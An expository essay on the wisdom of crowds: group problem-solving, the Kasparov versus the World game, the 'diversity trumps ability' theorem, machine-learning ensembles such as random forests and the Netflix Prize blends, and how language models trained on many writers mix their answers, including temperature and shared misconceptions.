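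| Puzzle | Solved alone | Solved in groups | Formula's figure for groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jealous husbands crossing a river | 3 of 21 | 3 of 5 | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 | 3 of 5 | 0% |
| Tower of Hanoi (moving stacked discs) | 2 of 21 | 2 of 5 | 33% |

Shaw thought the groups did better because their members talked to one another. Lorge and Solomon found that the difference on the first and third puzzles could be explained by chance, since four people are more likely than one to include somebody who can solve the puzzle. They rejected this explanation for the second puzzle, but the evidence against it is weak. If 13% of students could solve that puzzle, a group of four would succeed 43% of the time, but there would still be about a 5% chance that none of 21 students working alone would solve it.

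A group can also solve a puzzle that none of its members could solve alone, if one person can do the first stage and another can do the second. Suppose 15% of people can do both stages, 15% only the first and 15% only the second. A group of four then succeeds 61% of the time, compared with 48% if it needs one person who can do both. Lorge and Solomon chose these percentages to match Shaw's results, so the close fit is only weak evidence. However, 13 of the 21 students working alone got the first move of the first puzzle wrong, and none of the groups did.

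Later experiments also suggest that groups do well when members can show one another that an answer is right. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups with enough time performed as well as their best individuals, although very few of the ideas that came up only in discussion were correct. *The more the merrier?* reports that larger groups may not be preferable on complex problems whose answers are hard to demonstrate.

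### Answers that cannot be averaged

Suppose half of a boat's crew want to pass a rock 20 metres to the left, and the other half 20 metres to the right. Both courses are safe, but their average hits the rock. The usual guarantee for averaging fails here because the penalty for error is highest in the middle, so it is not convex.

A vote between left and right avoids the rock. But voting can cause a similar problem when a plan has several parts and people vote on each part separately. Here three friends are planning a holiday:

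| | Place | Month | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Alps | January | Skis |
| Ben | Alps | July | Hiking boots |
| Carla | Chile | July | Skis |
| Majority | Alps | July | Skis |

All three plans are sensible, since July is winter in Chile. The majority's plan, however, has the friends skiing in the Alps in midsummer. Voting on whole plans would avoid this, but it would select the most popular plan, which may not be the best.

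One alternative is to score the proposals and keep the best. Readers commenting on *Collective Wisdom*, a 2011 blog post by Henry Farrell, discuss FoldIt, an online game in which players fold a protein into the shape with the lowest energy. Players found the structure of an enzyme that had eluded biologists for more than a decade. One reader points out that the answer came from a few very good players, not from averaging everyone's attempts. The reader adds that leading protein scientists had designed the scoring, so the crowd depended on experts to check its answers.

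A group can also pass a solution from person to person so that each can improve it. In *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020) compared this method with picking the best of several independent solutions. The better method depended on the complexity of the problem and the skill of the solvers.

### Kasparov versus the World

In June 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, began an internet game against anyone who wanted to vote. He moved every other day. Four young players, acting as coaches, each recommended a reply, and the public had 18 hours to choose one. Marko and Haworth (1999) estimate in *The Kasparov-World Match* that about 5,000 people were soon voting, and that 90 to 95% of them saw only the coaches' recommendations. The others met on an online bulletin board, where 10 to 20 regulars became respected as analysts.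 Marko was the board's volunteer editor.

One of the coaches, 15-year-old Irina Krush, gathered the board's analysis and published detailed arguments for her recommendations. The public chose her move every time from move 10 to move 50. Krush also found the World's most celebrated move, the tenth, while studying positions on an old pocket chess set. According to *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999), she discussed it with two grandmasters before proposing it, and it won the vote narrowly. Kasparov called it "a great move, an important contribution to chess".

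After 50 moves, the World could still force a draw. The analysts on the board then lost two close votes in a row. On move 51, they wanted to move the king, but a pawn move won, and some people claimed to have stuffed the ballot. On move 52, the king move backed by two coaches beat the one the board preferred. Marko and Haworth thought this second vote was probably the one that crucially weakened the World's position, but later computer analysis shows that the World could still have drawn.

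The public lost the game on move 54 by playing a pawn sacrifice that Krush had recommended. *End of The World* (McShane, 2024) reports that modern computers indicate a draw after the queen move suggested by another coach, Étienne Bacrot. The other two coaches had suggested a different queen move, and Regan later came to believe that it would also have drawn, as he wrote on the web page *Kasparov Versus the World*. The public had kept the draw despite twice rejecting its best analysts' advice, then lost it by following Krush, the coach it trusted most, when the other three coaches were right.

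The analysts failed here because they could not check their answer. Chess players can often refute a bad move by finding a strong reply, but this ending had too many possibilities for people or the chess programs of the time to work through. Marko and Haworth report that Kasparov's shortest forced win after the mistake was 83 moves long, and that he did not find it in his analysis straight after the game. Four moves later, an email failure delayed Krush's recommendation, and the voters chose a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly. The World resigned in October.

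Kasparov's game against the World is weak evidence for the wisdom of thousands of ordinary players, because strong grandmasters helped the World. One of them, Alexander Khalifman, won the world chess federation's championship during the game. A fair test of the crowd would also need to show how Krush or Khalifman would have done playing alone against Kasparov.

Later games have had mixed results. In 2024, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat a team of online voters after they captured a pawn on move 14 and exposed themselves to a decisive attack. In 2025, more than 143,000 players drew with Magnus Carlsen. TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* quotes him as saying they had played "very, very sound chess". That team also had advisers, according to The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*.

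### The "diversity trumps ability" theorem

The analysts on the bulletin board improved one another's ideas until nobody could find a further improvement. Hong and Page (2004) model this kind of search mathematically in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In the model, a problem solver is a fixed procedure that starts from one possible solution and ends at another. Group members take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the result.

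The theorem needs these premises:

1. There are finitely many possible solutions. Each has a value that everyone agrees on, and one is the best.
2. Solvers never make a solution worse, and they gain nothing by going over their own result again. Two copies of a solver therefore do no better than one.
3. Every solver sometimes gets stuck before reaching the best solution.
4. Whenever the group has not yet reached the best solution, some solver in the pool can improve on what it has.
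5. One solver has a higher average result than any other.

The original version of the fourth premise required only that some solver would move to a different solution. Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), shows that the theorem is false under this version, because the new solution may be equally good and bring the group no closer to the best one. Assuming that no two solutions have the same value fixes the problem.

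In the following invented example, four possible solutions have values from 1 to 4.

| Value at the start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best solver | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Other solver | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.25 |
| Two copies of the best solver | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Both solvers together | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The best solver gets stuck at 2, and so does its copy. The weaker solver can move from 2 to 3, and the best solver can then move from 3 to 4.

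According to the theorem, a large enough group drawn at random from the pool will outperform an equally large group of the best individual solvers, if there are enough candidates. Thompson explains the proof with a die whose faces represent six solvers. Fifty throws include all six faces about 99.9% of the time, so a random group of 50 nearly always contains every solver and finds the best solution. The rival group consists of the best 50 solvers from 10,000 throws. These will almost certainly be 50 copies of the same solver, so they will all get stuck at the same point.

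Thompson objects that the theorem is trivial because its premises already imply that the whole pool always succeeds and that the best solver alone does not. Page has applied the theorem to an employer choosing 200 people from thousands, but employers cannot hire 50 copies of one applicant. The theorem also does not cover groups that lack some of the solvers in the pool. These objections are sound, so the theorem cannot serve as a proof about hiring.

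### Simulated searches

Hong and Page also ran a simulation with groups of only ten solvers. It places 2,000 points in a circle and gives each a random value. A solver is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20. The solver [3, 7, 12] checks the point 3 places ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then checks 7 places ahead, then 12, and repeats this until none of the steps leads to a higher value. There are 6,840 such solvers. Ten chosen at random did better as a group than the ten with the best individual results.

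Thompson reproduced this result but showed that the theorem does not explain it. On about 99% of random circles, the best point is more than 20 places ahead of the second-best, so every solver that reaches the second-best point gets stuck there, which breaks the fourth premise. Thompson also found that groups with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median random group, and concluded that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness.

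The philosopher Daniel Singer replied that Thompson's test measured diversity in the wrong way. Hong and Page's measure compares two lists position by position, so it treats [1, 2, 3] and [3, 1, 2] as completely different, although they contain the same steps. A group gets stuck only where none of its members' steps leads to a better point, so the number of different steps matters more than their order.

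Thompson's own lists support this reply. The ten best solvers have only 10 different step lengths between them, and three of the ten use the same three numbers in a different order. The random group that Thompson prints has 19, and an average random group would have about 16. On a random circle, the average point where a group can get stuck is better than about 94% of all points if the group has 16 step lengths, and about 92% if it has 10. The random group's advantage therefore comes from differences in method, but it is small. A group can also get the highest possible diversity score with only 10 step lengths, so Thompson's test does not rule out this explanation.

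The result also depends on the landscape, meaning how values vary from point to point. On a random landscape, a solver that does well has mostly been lucky and may not do well on the next one. Patrick Grim and colleagues ran the simulation on smoother landscapes, where neighbouring points have similar values and skill carries over better, and found that groups of the best solvers could beat random groups. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models do not reliably show when.

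*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research on real tasks, in which diversity tended to matter more than individual ability for estimating quantities but less for solving hard technical or mathematical problems.

### What the theorem licenses

The theorem supports choosing new members partly for what they can do when everyone else is stuck, but only if the group can tell when a proposal is an improvement. In such a group, a weaker solver with a new method may add more than someone who works exactly like the best solver. Budescu and Chen's contribution weights apply similar reasoning to forecasts by rewarding people for improving the crowd's forecast rather than for their individual scores.

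Ability still matters. The fourth premise requires that somebody can always make progress, and ten people with different methods may all be unable to solve a hard equation. The theorem concerns diversity of methods, not of age, sex or nationality. Choosing members by those traits would help in this model only if it brought in different methods, and we would need evidence about people to know whether it does.

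## Ensembles in machine learning

A machine-learning ensemble combines the outputs of a set of trained models into one output. Engineers decide what each model learns from, so they can deliberately make the models' errors less correlated, whereas it is largely a matter of luck whether the people in a crowd have different methods and information. The table shows four common ways to build an ensemble.

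| Method | What differs between members | How engineers combine the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Bagging | The sample of training examples | Vote or plain average |
| Random forest | The sample, and the inputs each tree may use at each step | Vote or plain average |
| Boosting | Each member trains on the errors of earlier ones | Weighted vote or running total |
| Stacking | Often the type of model | A further model learns how to combine them |

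### Bagging and random forests

Bagging and random forests usually combine decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions about a case, such as whether a loan applicant earns more than £30,000, with a prediction at the end of each branch. A small change in the training examples can change the first few questions and produce a very different tree.

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced bagging in 1996. It works as follows:

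1. From a training set of N examples, draw N at random, putting each one back before drawing the next.
2. Train a tree on this sample.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times.
4. Let the trees vote on a category, or average their answers if the question asks for a number.

Each bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the training examples and repeats some of the others, so the trees are trained on different data. Because a tree isn't trained on the examples its sample leaves out, those examples can be used to test it without setting aside separate data.

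Bagged trees can still be too alike. If income is by far the best predictor of loan defaults, nearly every tree will split the data on income first. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, therefore added a second source of randomness by restricting the choice at each split to a small random group of inputs. With 60 inputs, Breiman tried groups of one and six.

Breiman proved that a random forest's error approaches a limit as the number of trees grows, so adding trees does not cause overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training data. The limit may be above zero because all the trees depend on the same original training data.

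On 19 data sets, Breiman's random forests made between 22% and 89% fewer errors than their individual trees did on average. This comparison somewhat overstates the forests' advantage, because restricting the variables available at each split can make each tree less accurate than one built for use alone.

### Strength and correlation

Breiman also derived an upper limit on a forest's error. If 70% of the trees vote for the right category and 20% for the most popular wrong one, the margin is the difference, 0.5. The forest is wrong when the margin is negative. The strength of the trees, s, is the average margin over all cases. With two categories, s is twice the trees' average accuracy, minus one, so trees that are right 80% of the time have a strength of 0.6.

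The derivation has two steps. First, by Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the margin falls from its average of s to below zero is at most the margin's variance divided by s². Second, that variance is at most ρ(1 − s²), where ρ is the mean correlation between trees. With two categories, this is the correlation between one tree being right and another being right. Together these give

forest's error ≤ ρ(1 − s²)/s².

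The table compares two forests with two categories. Its last row gives the error of a very large forest, estimated with the beta distribution from the earlier model of voters in a network.

| | Stronger trees | Weaker trees |
|---|---|---|
| Strength, s | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Correlation, ρ | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average tree's error | 20% | 25% |
| Breiman's upper limit | 36% | 30% |
| Forest's error in the beta model | 8% | 5% |

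The limit on error is lower for the forest of weaker trees because their lower correlation more than makes up for their lower strength. The limit alone does not prove that this forest is the better one, or even that either forest is more accurate than its average tree. Breiman expected the limit to be loose and used it mainly as a guide. In the beta model, however, the forest of weaker trees is more accurate.

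Less accurate trees also formed a more accurate forest in one of Breiman's experiments, on a data set with four categories of vehicle. Trees that chose among single inputs were wrong 33% of the time on average, and their forest was wrong 26% of the time. Trees that chose among random combinations of three inputs were wrong 39% of the time, but their forest was wrong only 23% of the time.

Weaker trees are not always better. Breiman created an artificial problem with ten categories and 1,000 inputs, each carrying very little information. Even someone who knew the exact probabilities behind the data would have been wrong 1% of the time.

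| Inputs available at each question | Strength | Correlation | Average tree's error | Forest's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.012 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.045 | 65% | 3.0% |
| 25 | 0.28 | 0.065 | 60% | 2.8% |

Allowing more inputs made the trees more alike but also stronger, and the forest improved. But even a forest whose average tree was wrong on 60% of cases was itself wrong on less than 3%. This was possible because there were ten categories, so the trees' wrong votes were split among the nine incorrect ones.

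### Boosting

In bagging, no tree affects any other. Boosting trains the members one after another, using the known answers to focus each new member on the mistakes that remain. AdaBoost, a method by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, does this by changing how much each example counts.

Suppose the first tree gets two of ten equally weighted examples wrong. AdaBoost raises the weight of those two until they count for as much as the other eight. Under the new weights, the first tree would have only 50% accuracy, so the second tree has to learn something different to do well. After many rounds, the trees vote, each with weight ln((1 − e)/e), where e is the tree's error on the weighted examples it trained on. The same formula gives the best weights for independent voters of known competence.

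Gradient boosting, a related method, trains each new tree to predict the error left by the earlier trees. If the right answer is 4 and the trees so far predict 3.2, the next tree learns to predict 0.8. The algorithm adds a fraction of that output, perhaps a tenth, which moves the prediction to 3.28. Each new tree therefore estimates a correction to the earlier trees' prediction rather than the answer itself.

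A boosted ensemble gets its accuracy from repeated feedback on the truth, so it is not a crowd of independent judges. A panel forecasting next year's inflation has no such feedback. Boosting is also more sensitive than a random forest to wrong feedback. When Breiman changed 5% of the training labels at random in nine data sets, AdaBoost's error rate rose by an average of 21%, and that of a random forest by 2%. AdaBoost kept raising the weight of the mislabelled examples because the trees' predictions kept failing to match the false labels.

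However, low correlation may also explain part of boosting's success. Breiman conjectured that AdaBoost behaves like a random forest in its later rounds. In one test, he trained a forest using weights drawn at random from the sets AdaBoost had produced. On breast cancer data, the forest's error was 2.94% and AdaBoost's was 2.91%.

### Stacking and the Netflix Prize

Stacking is useful when the members are different kinds of model and some deserve more weight than others. The engineer trains the members on part of the data and records their predictions for the rest. Another model then learns to turn those predictions into the right answers. This model must learn from examples the members have not seen, or a member that had memorised its training data would look perfect and get all the weight.

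The Netflix Prize made this approach famous. In 2006, the film rental company Netflix released about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, by 480,000 customers. It offered $1 million for predictions of withheld ratings with a root mean squared error 10% below that of its own system, Cinematch. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) reports that more than 50,000 contestants took part.

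BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three teams, won the Netflix Prize in 2009 with an error of 0.8567, 10.06% below the 0.9525 of Netflix's own system, Cinematch. A rival alliance called The Ensemble matched the winning score to four decimal places but submitted its entry 20 minutes later.

Those scores come from the test set, the half of the withheld ratings that decided the prize. A public leaderboard showed scores on the other half, the quiz set, which also allows a comparison with single models.

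| Predictions | Error on the quiz set |
|---|---|
| Cinematch | 0.9514 |
| Best single model from one of the winning teams | 0.8713 |
| Blend of 107 models that won an interim prize in 2007 | 0.8712 |
| Boosted trees combining 75 models | 0.8606 |
| Boosted trees combining 454 models | 0.8603 |
| Winning blend | 0.8554 |

The single model comes from Piotte and Chabbert (2009), in *The Pragmatic Theory solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*. It was also among their best on held-out training data, so they could have picked it beforehand. The winning blend's error was only 1.8% lower, and the single model achieved more than four-fifths of the blend's improvement over Cinematch, but no single model came close to winning. Better modelling had by then brought the single model roughly level with the 107-model blend from two years earlier.

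The two rows for boosted trees come from Koren (2009), *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*. Adding 379 models to the first 75 reduced the error by only 0.0003. The models' predictions overlapped heavily, and a teammate's procedure had picked the first 75 for what they added to the blend.

The teams also deliberately made some models less accurate to improve the blend. *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Töscher, Jahrer and Bell, 2009) describes training models in sequence and stopping each one when the blend's error was lowest, even though the model's own error had risen by then.

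Panels of economists often have too few past results for estimated weights to beat equal ones. The Netflix teams had 1.4 million held-out ratings. By the formula for the error added by estimating weights, fitting 800 weights to that many ratings raises the expected squared error by only about 0.06%.

For the final blend, the winners even fitted weights to the quiz set, whose ratings they had never seen. They needed to know how closely each model's predictions x matched the true ratings y, which depends on the sum of their products:

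Σxy = ½[Σx² + Σy² − Σ(x − y)²].

They could calculate the first sum from their own predictions, the second from published statistics about the ratings, and the third from the leaderboard, which showed each submission's error. Using this feedback made the quiz score slightly too favourable, which is one reason to rely on the test score for the final result.

### What ensembles still add

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested 16 types of model on 51 data sets of the kind found in spreadsheets. For most types, they tried a default version and 200 random configurations of the settings that an engineer chooses before training. They then compared the best configuration, chosen on held-out data, with a weighted ensemble of configurations of the same type.

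With ensembling, three model types ranked above CatBoost, which came fourth in the benchmark. All three would have ranked below it if each had used only its best configuration. An ensemble across all the model types did better overall than any single type. However, the benchmark ranks models by how often they beat one another, so a high rank does not show how much an ensemble reduces error.

The gain in accuracy can be modest. *LoMETab* (2026) lists a standard neural network's score on a wine data set as 0.778 for a single model and 0.791 for an ensemble. The single model's score varied by about 0.015 from run to run, so a lucky run could have matched the ensemble. Most of the gain also comes from the first few members. *TabICLv2* (2026) tested ensembles of up to 32 members and found that eight gave most of the improvement.

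Ensembles also protect against choosing the wrong model. *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares six models that had been trained on many other tables. On a typical data set, the best was about two percentage points more accurate than the worst, but on 24% of data sets the gap was more than five points. No model was best on every data set, so anyone who committed to one risked substantially lower accuracy on some of them.

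Pooling adds little when the members make the same errors. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) tested models on data calculated from physical formulas, with no random noise. Combining differently tuned versions of a model measurably improved only one type of model. For the others, the procedure usually gave all the weight to the best version, because the versions had converged on the same function and made the same errors.

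### Distillation

An ensemble can be too expensive to use, since a hundred models cost roughly a hundred times as much to run as one. Piotte and Chabbert considered their own collection impractical for a commercial service. Distillation reduces the cost by training one model, called the student, to reproduce the ensemble's output:

1. Train the ensemble.
2. Record its combined output for many examples, which need not have known answers.
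3. Train the student to give the same output for each example.

The student learns from more detailed information than the original labels contain. A label may identify a handwritten digit only as a 7. The ensemble might give it a 70% chance of being a 7, 25% of being a 1 and 5% of being a 9, so the student also learns that this 7 looks rather like a 1.

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised distillation in a 2015 paper, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. In their speech recognition test, a single model classified 58.9% of short stretches of sound correctly, and an ensemble of ten classified 61.1%. A single "student" model trained on the ensemble's output classified 60.8%, keeping most of the ensemble's advantage without the need to run ten models.

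A student model can be more accurate than every member of the ensemble because it learns from their combined predictions. But it also learns the errors the members share. Because it gives only one answer, its users can't see where the members disagreed.

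## Models trained on many people's writing

Distillation trains one model to reproduce the combined predictions of many others. Training a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is similar, but the crowd consists of people. Engineers collect text by millions of writers and train a neural network to predict each next word or piece of a word.

### The learned mixture

For each prediction, the training penalty is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose 40% of the writers who name the capital of Pennsylvania write "Harrisburg" and 60% write "Philadelphia". If the model gives Harrisburg a probability of q, its average penalty is

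−0.4 ln q − 0.6 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest when q is 0.4. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by matching how often writers give each answer. If k writers contribute equally, the ideal model learns the mixture

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x),

where fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that writer i would continue the text x with y. In practice, someone who posts ten times as much has ten times the influence.

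*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) shows such a mixture in four language models that were trained further on text giving two conflicting answers to the same question. Afterwards, GPT-2 XL gave the two answers average probabilities of 43% and 41%, and the other three models were just as evenly split.

A model trained on many people's writing learns a mixture of their answers, not an average. If half the writers say to pass a rock on the left and half say on the right, the model will say left half the time and right half the time. It will not recommend the average of the two, which would hit the rock. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that people who call these models "the average of the internet" confuse the learned probabilities with particular outputs. The outputs also depend on the wording of the question and on how the software picks words.

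### Why imitation alone cannot beat the best writer

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked whether a model that imitates several experts can outperform all of them, which they call transcendence. They first proved that perfect imitation is not enough. A perfect imitator answers as if it picked an expert at random for each question. If R is the share of questions answered correctly, then

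R(model) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ the highest R(fᵢ).

If three writers are right on 30%, 40% and 50% of questions, the model is right on 40%, which matches the expected score of a writer drawn at random and is below the best writer's score. More text or a bigger network would not help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit.

The proof also assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question and that the model's answers follow the learned probabilities exactly. Changing either assumption can allow the model to outperform the best expert.

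The limit applies to text in which people give their own answers, but some text records things the writer could not have predicted. A nurse can record a patient's temperature by reading a thermometer, but a model predicting the nurse's notes has to forecast it. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book about the dangers of AI, argues on these grounds that learning to predict people can in principle produce a model that surpasses them. This is a sound point about what the training rewards, but it does not show how much of this ability any model has learned.

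### Temperature as voting

Before picking a word, the software can adjust the model's probabilities with a setting called temperature, τ. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most probable answers, and near zero the model nearly always gives the top one. With two possible answers, this method is the same as the extremizing formula with a = 1/τ.

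The table shows the probability of each answer, in two cases, for a model that has perfectly learned the mix of writers' answers to a question. In the first case, 40% of writers give the right answer and the other 60% are split evenly among six wrong ones. In the second, 40% are still right, but 45% share one misconception and the remaining 15% are split among three other answers.

| Temperature | Scattered errors: right answer | Shared misconception: right answer | Shared misconception: the misconception |
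|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 43% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 38% | 62% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 24% | 76% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

At a low temperature, a model nearly always gives the most common answer among the writers it was trained on. If 40% of them are right and the errors are scattered, the model is nearly always right, but if 45% share a misconception, it is nearly always wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe low temperature as a majority vote among the experts, although "plurality" is more accurate. They prove that a model can beat every expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if its most probable answers do.

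The vote can succeed even when very few voters know the answer. For example, ten specialists in different fields might answer questions with ten possible answers each. On any question, one specialist knows the answer and the other nine guess at random. A model trained on their responses would give the right answer a probability of 19% and each wrong one 9%. Each specialist is right on only 19% of questions across all fields, but the model's top answer is always right.

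A model can even outperform a single person whose writing it imitates. If that person usually gives the right answer but sometimes makes a random slip, sampling from the model at a low temperature removes the slips.

However, the model's probabilities are for particular wordings rather than opinions. If 40% of writers know the right answer but split evenly between two phrasings, a wrong answer that 30% of writers give in identical words will be the most probable. A person counting votes would treat the two phrasings as the same answer.

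### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess, where ratings measure skill well. Their dataset contained about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included only the written moves and result of each game, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

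The researchers tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. They rated the models by having them play the chess program Stockfish at three settings, with ratings of about 1550, 1840 and 2140. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but at a temperature of 1 they did not exceed their caps. This is a strict comparison, because the cap is the highest rating in the training data, and anyone could have used the ratings to pick the best players beforehand. The margin was also large, since a player rated 1450 should score about 93% of the points against one rated 1000.

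The improvement came mainly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by an average of about two percentage points per position, but by more than five in some. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious mistake, and different players make different mistakes, so the vote removes many of them. Even at the low temperature, the model chose Stockfish's preferred move only 30% of the time, compared with 23% at a temperature of 1.

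The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training data were not diverse enough. In their view, a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. As evidence, they report that in positions that occurred at least 100 times, players' moves varied most in the data capped at 1000 and least in the data capped at 1500.

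This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers measured the spread of answers, not the correlation between errors. Better players would agree more often because more of them find the good moves. Most positions in the middle of a game are also too rare to measure this way. Alternatively, a small model playing without a board may be unable to get much beyond 1500, whatever games it learns from. The experiment cannot rule this out, since the other two models also stopped at about that level.

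The researchers also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. This supports the idea that lower temperatures remove errors, but it does not show that the models beat the people who wrote their training text.

### Denoising, selection and generalization

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform the experts it learned from. The first is voting, which the paper calls denoising. The second, selection, relies on experts writing more about what they know. The third, generalization, combines facts that different experts know into an answer that none of them could give alone.

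They tested all three with simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. They took a real network of facts, such as who was born where, and replaced the names with invented ones, so that a model could not already know the answers.

In the denoising test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent errors on the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its top answer. For a typical question, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert, as expected from the proof.

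Selection can work even when many people share a misconception, because those people may not write much about the subject. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 60%. The next table shows how a model that perfectly imitates both would score at a temperature of 1.

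| Share of the text in each field written by its expert | Model's score |
|---|---|
| 90% | 84% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 10% | 36% |

The model beats both experts in the first row without any voting, because the question itself determines whose writing it mostly imitates. With two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence by this route requires

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0,

where rₐ is how well expert a does on a question, gₐ is the share of the text on that question that a writes, and E is the average over all questions. In other words, the experts must tend to write more where they are better. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer knew more than the doctor about everything and wrote most of the text, the condition would hold, but the model still could not beat the lawyer.

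In the selection experiments, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain subjects. With enough experts, the model answered nearly every question correctly, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to their subjects. But all the experts kept to their subjects more strictly than many people on the internet do. Even at the loosest setting, an expert was five times as likely to write down a fact from a subject they knew completely as one from a subject they knew nothing about.

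Generalization was harder. The test used two-step questions, such as asking for the mayor of the town where a person was born, in which one expert knew the birthplace and another knew the mayor. The training text included up to 80,000 examples of two-step facts that a single expert knew, to show the model the format.

| Method | Correct on two-step questions no expert could answer |
|---|---|
| Guessing from which names often appear together | 20% |
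| Model answers directly | 34% |
| Same, with more varied phrasing in the training text | 37% |
| Model first writes out the middle step | over 60% |

The models knew nearly all the single facts, so most of the failures in the second row came from not connecting them. Writing out the middle step, here the name of the town, splits the question into two, each of which some expert can answer. A group of puzzle solvers can succeed in the same way when one member can do the first stage and another the second. The model still failed on many of these questions, so reading all the necessary facts does not guarantee that a model will combine them.

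### Misconceptions that many writers share

If a misconception is common enough in the training text, better imitation and a lower temperature both make the model more likely to repeat it. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of how often models repeat common human errors, calls these errors imitative falsehoods. At the time, the largest models were much less truthful on it than people, and the paper said that making models bigger was unlikely to fix the problem.

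Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, directly compared scattered and consistent errors. He trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in the other they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. A model that only matched the frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of one half.

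| Largest of the four main models | Random errors | Consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of probability on the correct solution | 59% | 49% |
| Correct when the model gives its top answer | 53% | 36% |

In both versions, half of the solutions were wrong, but the model solved many more problems when the errors were random. The first row also shows that the model modestly preferred correct solutions to random errors, beyond what frequency alone would produce. It showed no such preference for correct solutions over those that followed the false rule, although a differently constructed false rule in another experiment did lose some probability. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when it supplied 80%, they preferred it in 90%. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and train on much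 more varied text.

Frequency also matters in models trained on ordinary text. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that a small model was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers were common in its training text as on questions whose answers were rare. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 32 recent models 1,094 questions on which reliable sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both answers on only 52% of questions and usually gave just one on the rest. Models were more likely to leave out an answer when one was much more common than the other in a large collection of web text. This shows how a common answer can crowd out a rarer one, though it does not measure belief in falsehoods, since reliable sources supported both answers.

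Models can also choose a wrong answer because it is a well-known name. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, gave models multiple-choice questions and changed only how famous the wrong options were. When every wrong option was more famous than the right one, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 58.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 62.8% to 55.4%. Several smaller models did as well as before or slightly better, perhaps because some of the famous names were obviously irrelevant.

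The researchers also emphasise a strong correlation between choosing famous options and being wrong. The design partly guarantees this correlation, because every wrong choice on these questions is more famous than the right one. The drops in accuracy are better evidence, but they are modest.

Models do not simply repeat what most people believe. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models about 50 myths, such as the claim that handwriting reveals personality. The models accepted between 8% and 24% of them, compared with 63% and 51% in two sets of human results. The gap is large, though all 50 statements were false, so a model inclined to answer "false" would do well without knowing much.

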